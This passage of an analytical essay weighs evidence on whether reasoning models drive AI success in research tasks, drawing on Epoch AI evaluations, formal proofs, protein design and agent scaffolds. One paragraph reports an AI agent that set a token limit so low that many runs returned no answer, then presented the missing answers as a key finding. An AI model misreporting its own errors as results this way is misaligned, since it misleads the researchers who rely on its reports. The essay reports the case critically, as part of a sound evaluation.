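Ye and colleagues attribute such gains to better use of the same evidence, but the models without tools had no access to the files. A model that hasn't seen a professor's earlier papers can't be expected to identify which anonymous new paper is theirs. The large gain on that task shows that information helps, and the flat result on awards may mean that the files held little that predicts a prize. A fairer baseline would give a model without tools the relevant records in its prompt.

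This experiment supports only the point that agents often fail at research tasks because they run out of budget. It doesn't distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones either.

### Results from late 2026

The models of 2026 are far stronger than o1-preview, and their most secure scientific results are in mathematics. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's new AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This kind of proof is written for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement is the complete formal proof.

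One false step would make such a proof worthless, which is the situation the horizon formula describes. But a proof assistant rejects the false step, so the model can repair it before building on it. Long reasoning is most useful under these conditions, since the model can try many arguments and the proof assistant checks whether each one is sound.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins through reasoning and code. The results are given in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, reported 19%.

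The two rates come from separate experiments, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the models. Specialized models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and picked the candidates to test, so the 10.9% measures the performance of the whole system.

Another experiment started from antibody parts that already worked. GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) attached to their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies, 179 (66%) kept their ability to bind. These rates are much higher, as expected when the model changes a working molecule instead of inventing one. All these tests measure binding, which is necessary but not sufficient for a protein to be a drug.

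Models have done less well on research that has no ready-made way to check the results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades their work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. No error message could have caught this mistake, because the code had correctly applied the limit GPT-6 Astra set.

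The next month, Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, which is odd because they can check and revise their work at length. One explanation is that these tasks, unlike proofs or Kaggle competitions, give a model no feedback when its first idea is weak.

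Agents need more than a way to score their attempts, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents could run experiments and measure the results, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gave. This was a single target, so the result is weak evidence of how often models could match human inventions in general. But the agents fell far short even though they could measure their results, which suggests that they lacked good enough ideas to test.

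### Competing explanations

None of these 2026 results includes a run with reasoning turned off, so they can't show what reasoning contributed. The older experiments provide some evidence of its contribution, but they support other causes at least as well as reasoning.

The best-supported cause is feedback from running code. Chen and colleagues tried six models in both set-ups, from Llama 3.1 70B to o1-preview, and all six solved more tasks with self-debug. Each comparison used the same model, so the gain came from the software and the extra computation it used.

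Scaffolds also have large effects, and one with more tools isn't necessarily better. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.4% of the tasks with simple self-debug and 21.6% in OpenHands, which provides a web browser, a command line and a file editor. OpenHands also cost 17 times as much, and the model struggled with its special commands for editing files. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) likewise reports that the same base model can perform dramatically differently in different scaffolds.

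Better base models and other kinds of training explain some of the progress that people credit to reasoning. On the ScienceAgentBench leaderboard, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 24.5% of the tasks for $7.42, while the reasoning model R1 solved 23.5% for $18.24. Training on the task itself can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained on a Kaggle essay-grading contest and scored 0.746. GPT-4o scored 0.720 with the AIDE agent scaffold and 0.533 with the MLAB scaffold. This is only one contest, and the difference between 0.746 and 0.720 is within the margin of error.

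The evidence that longer context windows helped is weaker, because none of these experiments changed only the context length. MLAB's agents sometimes filled their windows by opening files thousands of lines long, so longer windows would presumably have helped them. Kosmos, however, completes 12-hour runs by keeping its findings in a separate record.

The choice of field may also make reasoning models look more useful than they are. AlphaEvolve, for example, found new mathematics using non-reasoning models and an automatic evaluator. When a reasoning model solves a problem that can be checked automatically, its success is partly due to the evaluator, and a weaker model might also have succeeded with more attempts.

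There is good evidence that o1-preview wrote better programs than the ordinary models of its time and completed more long jobs in the same scaffold. The evidence that reasoning caused all of that difference is weaker, because higher reasoning settings helped o4-mini and Opus 4.1 so little. It is plausible that reasoning models made projects as long as Kosmos's possible, but this is untested. Researchers could test it by running such a system on the same datasets with its models' reasoning on and off, at equal cost, and having scientists check the reports without knowing which were which.
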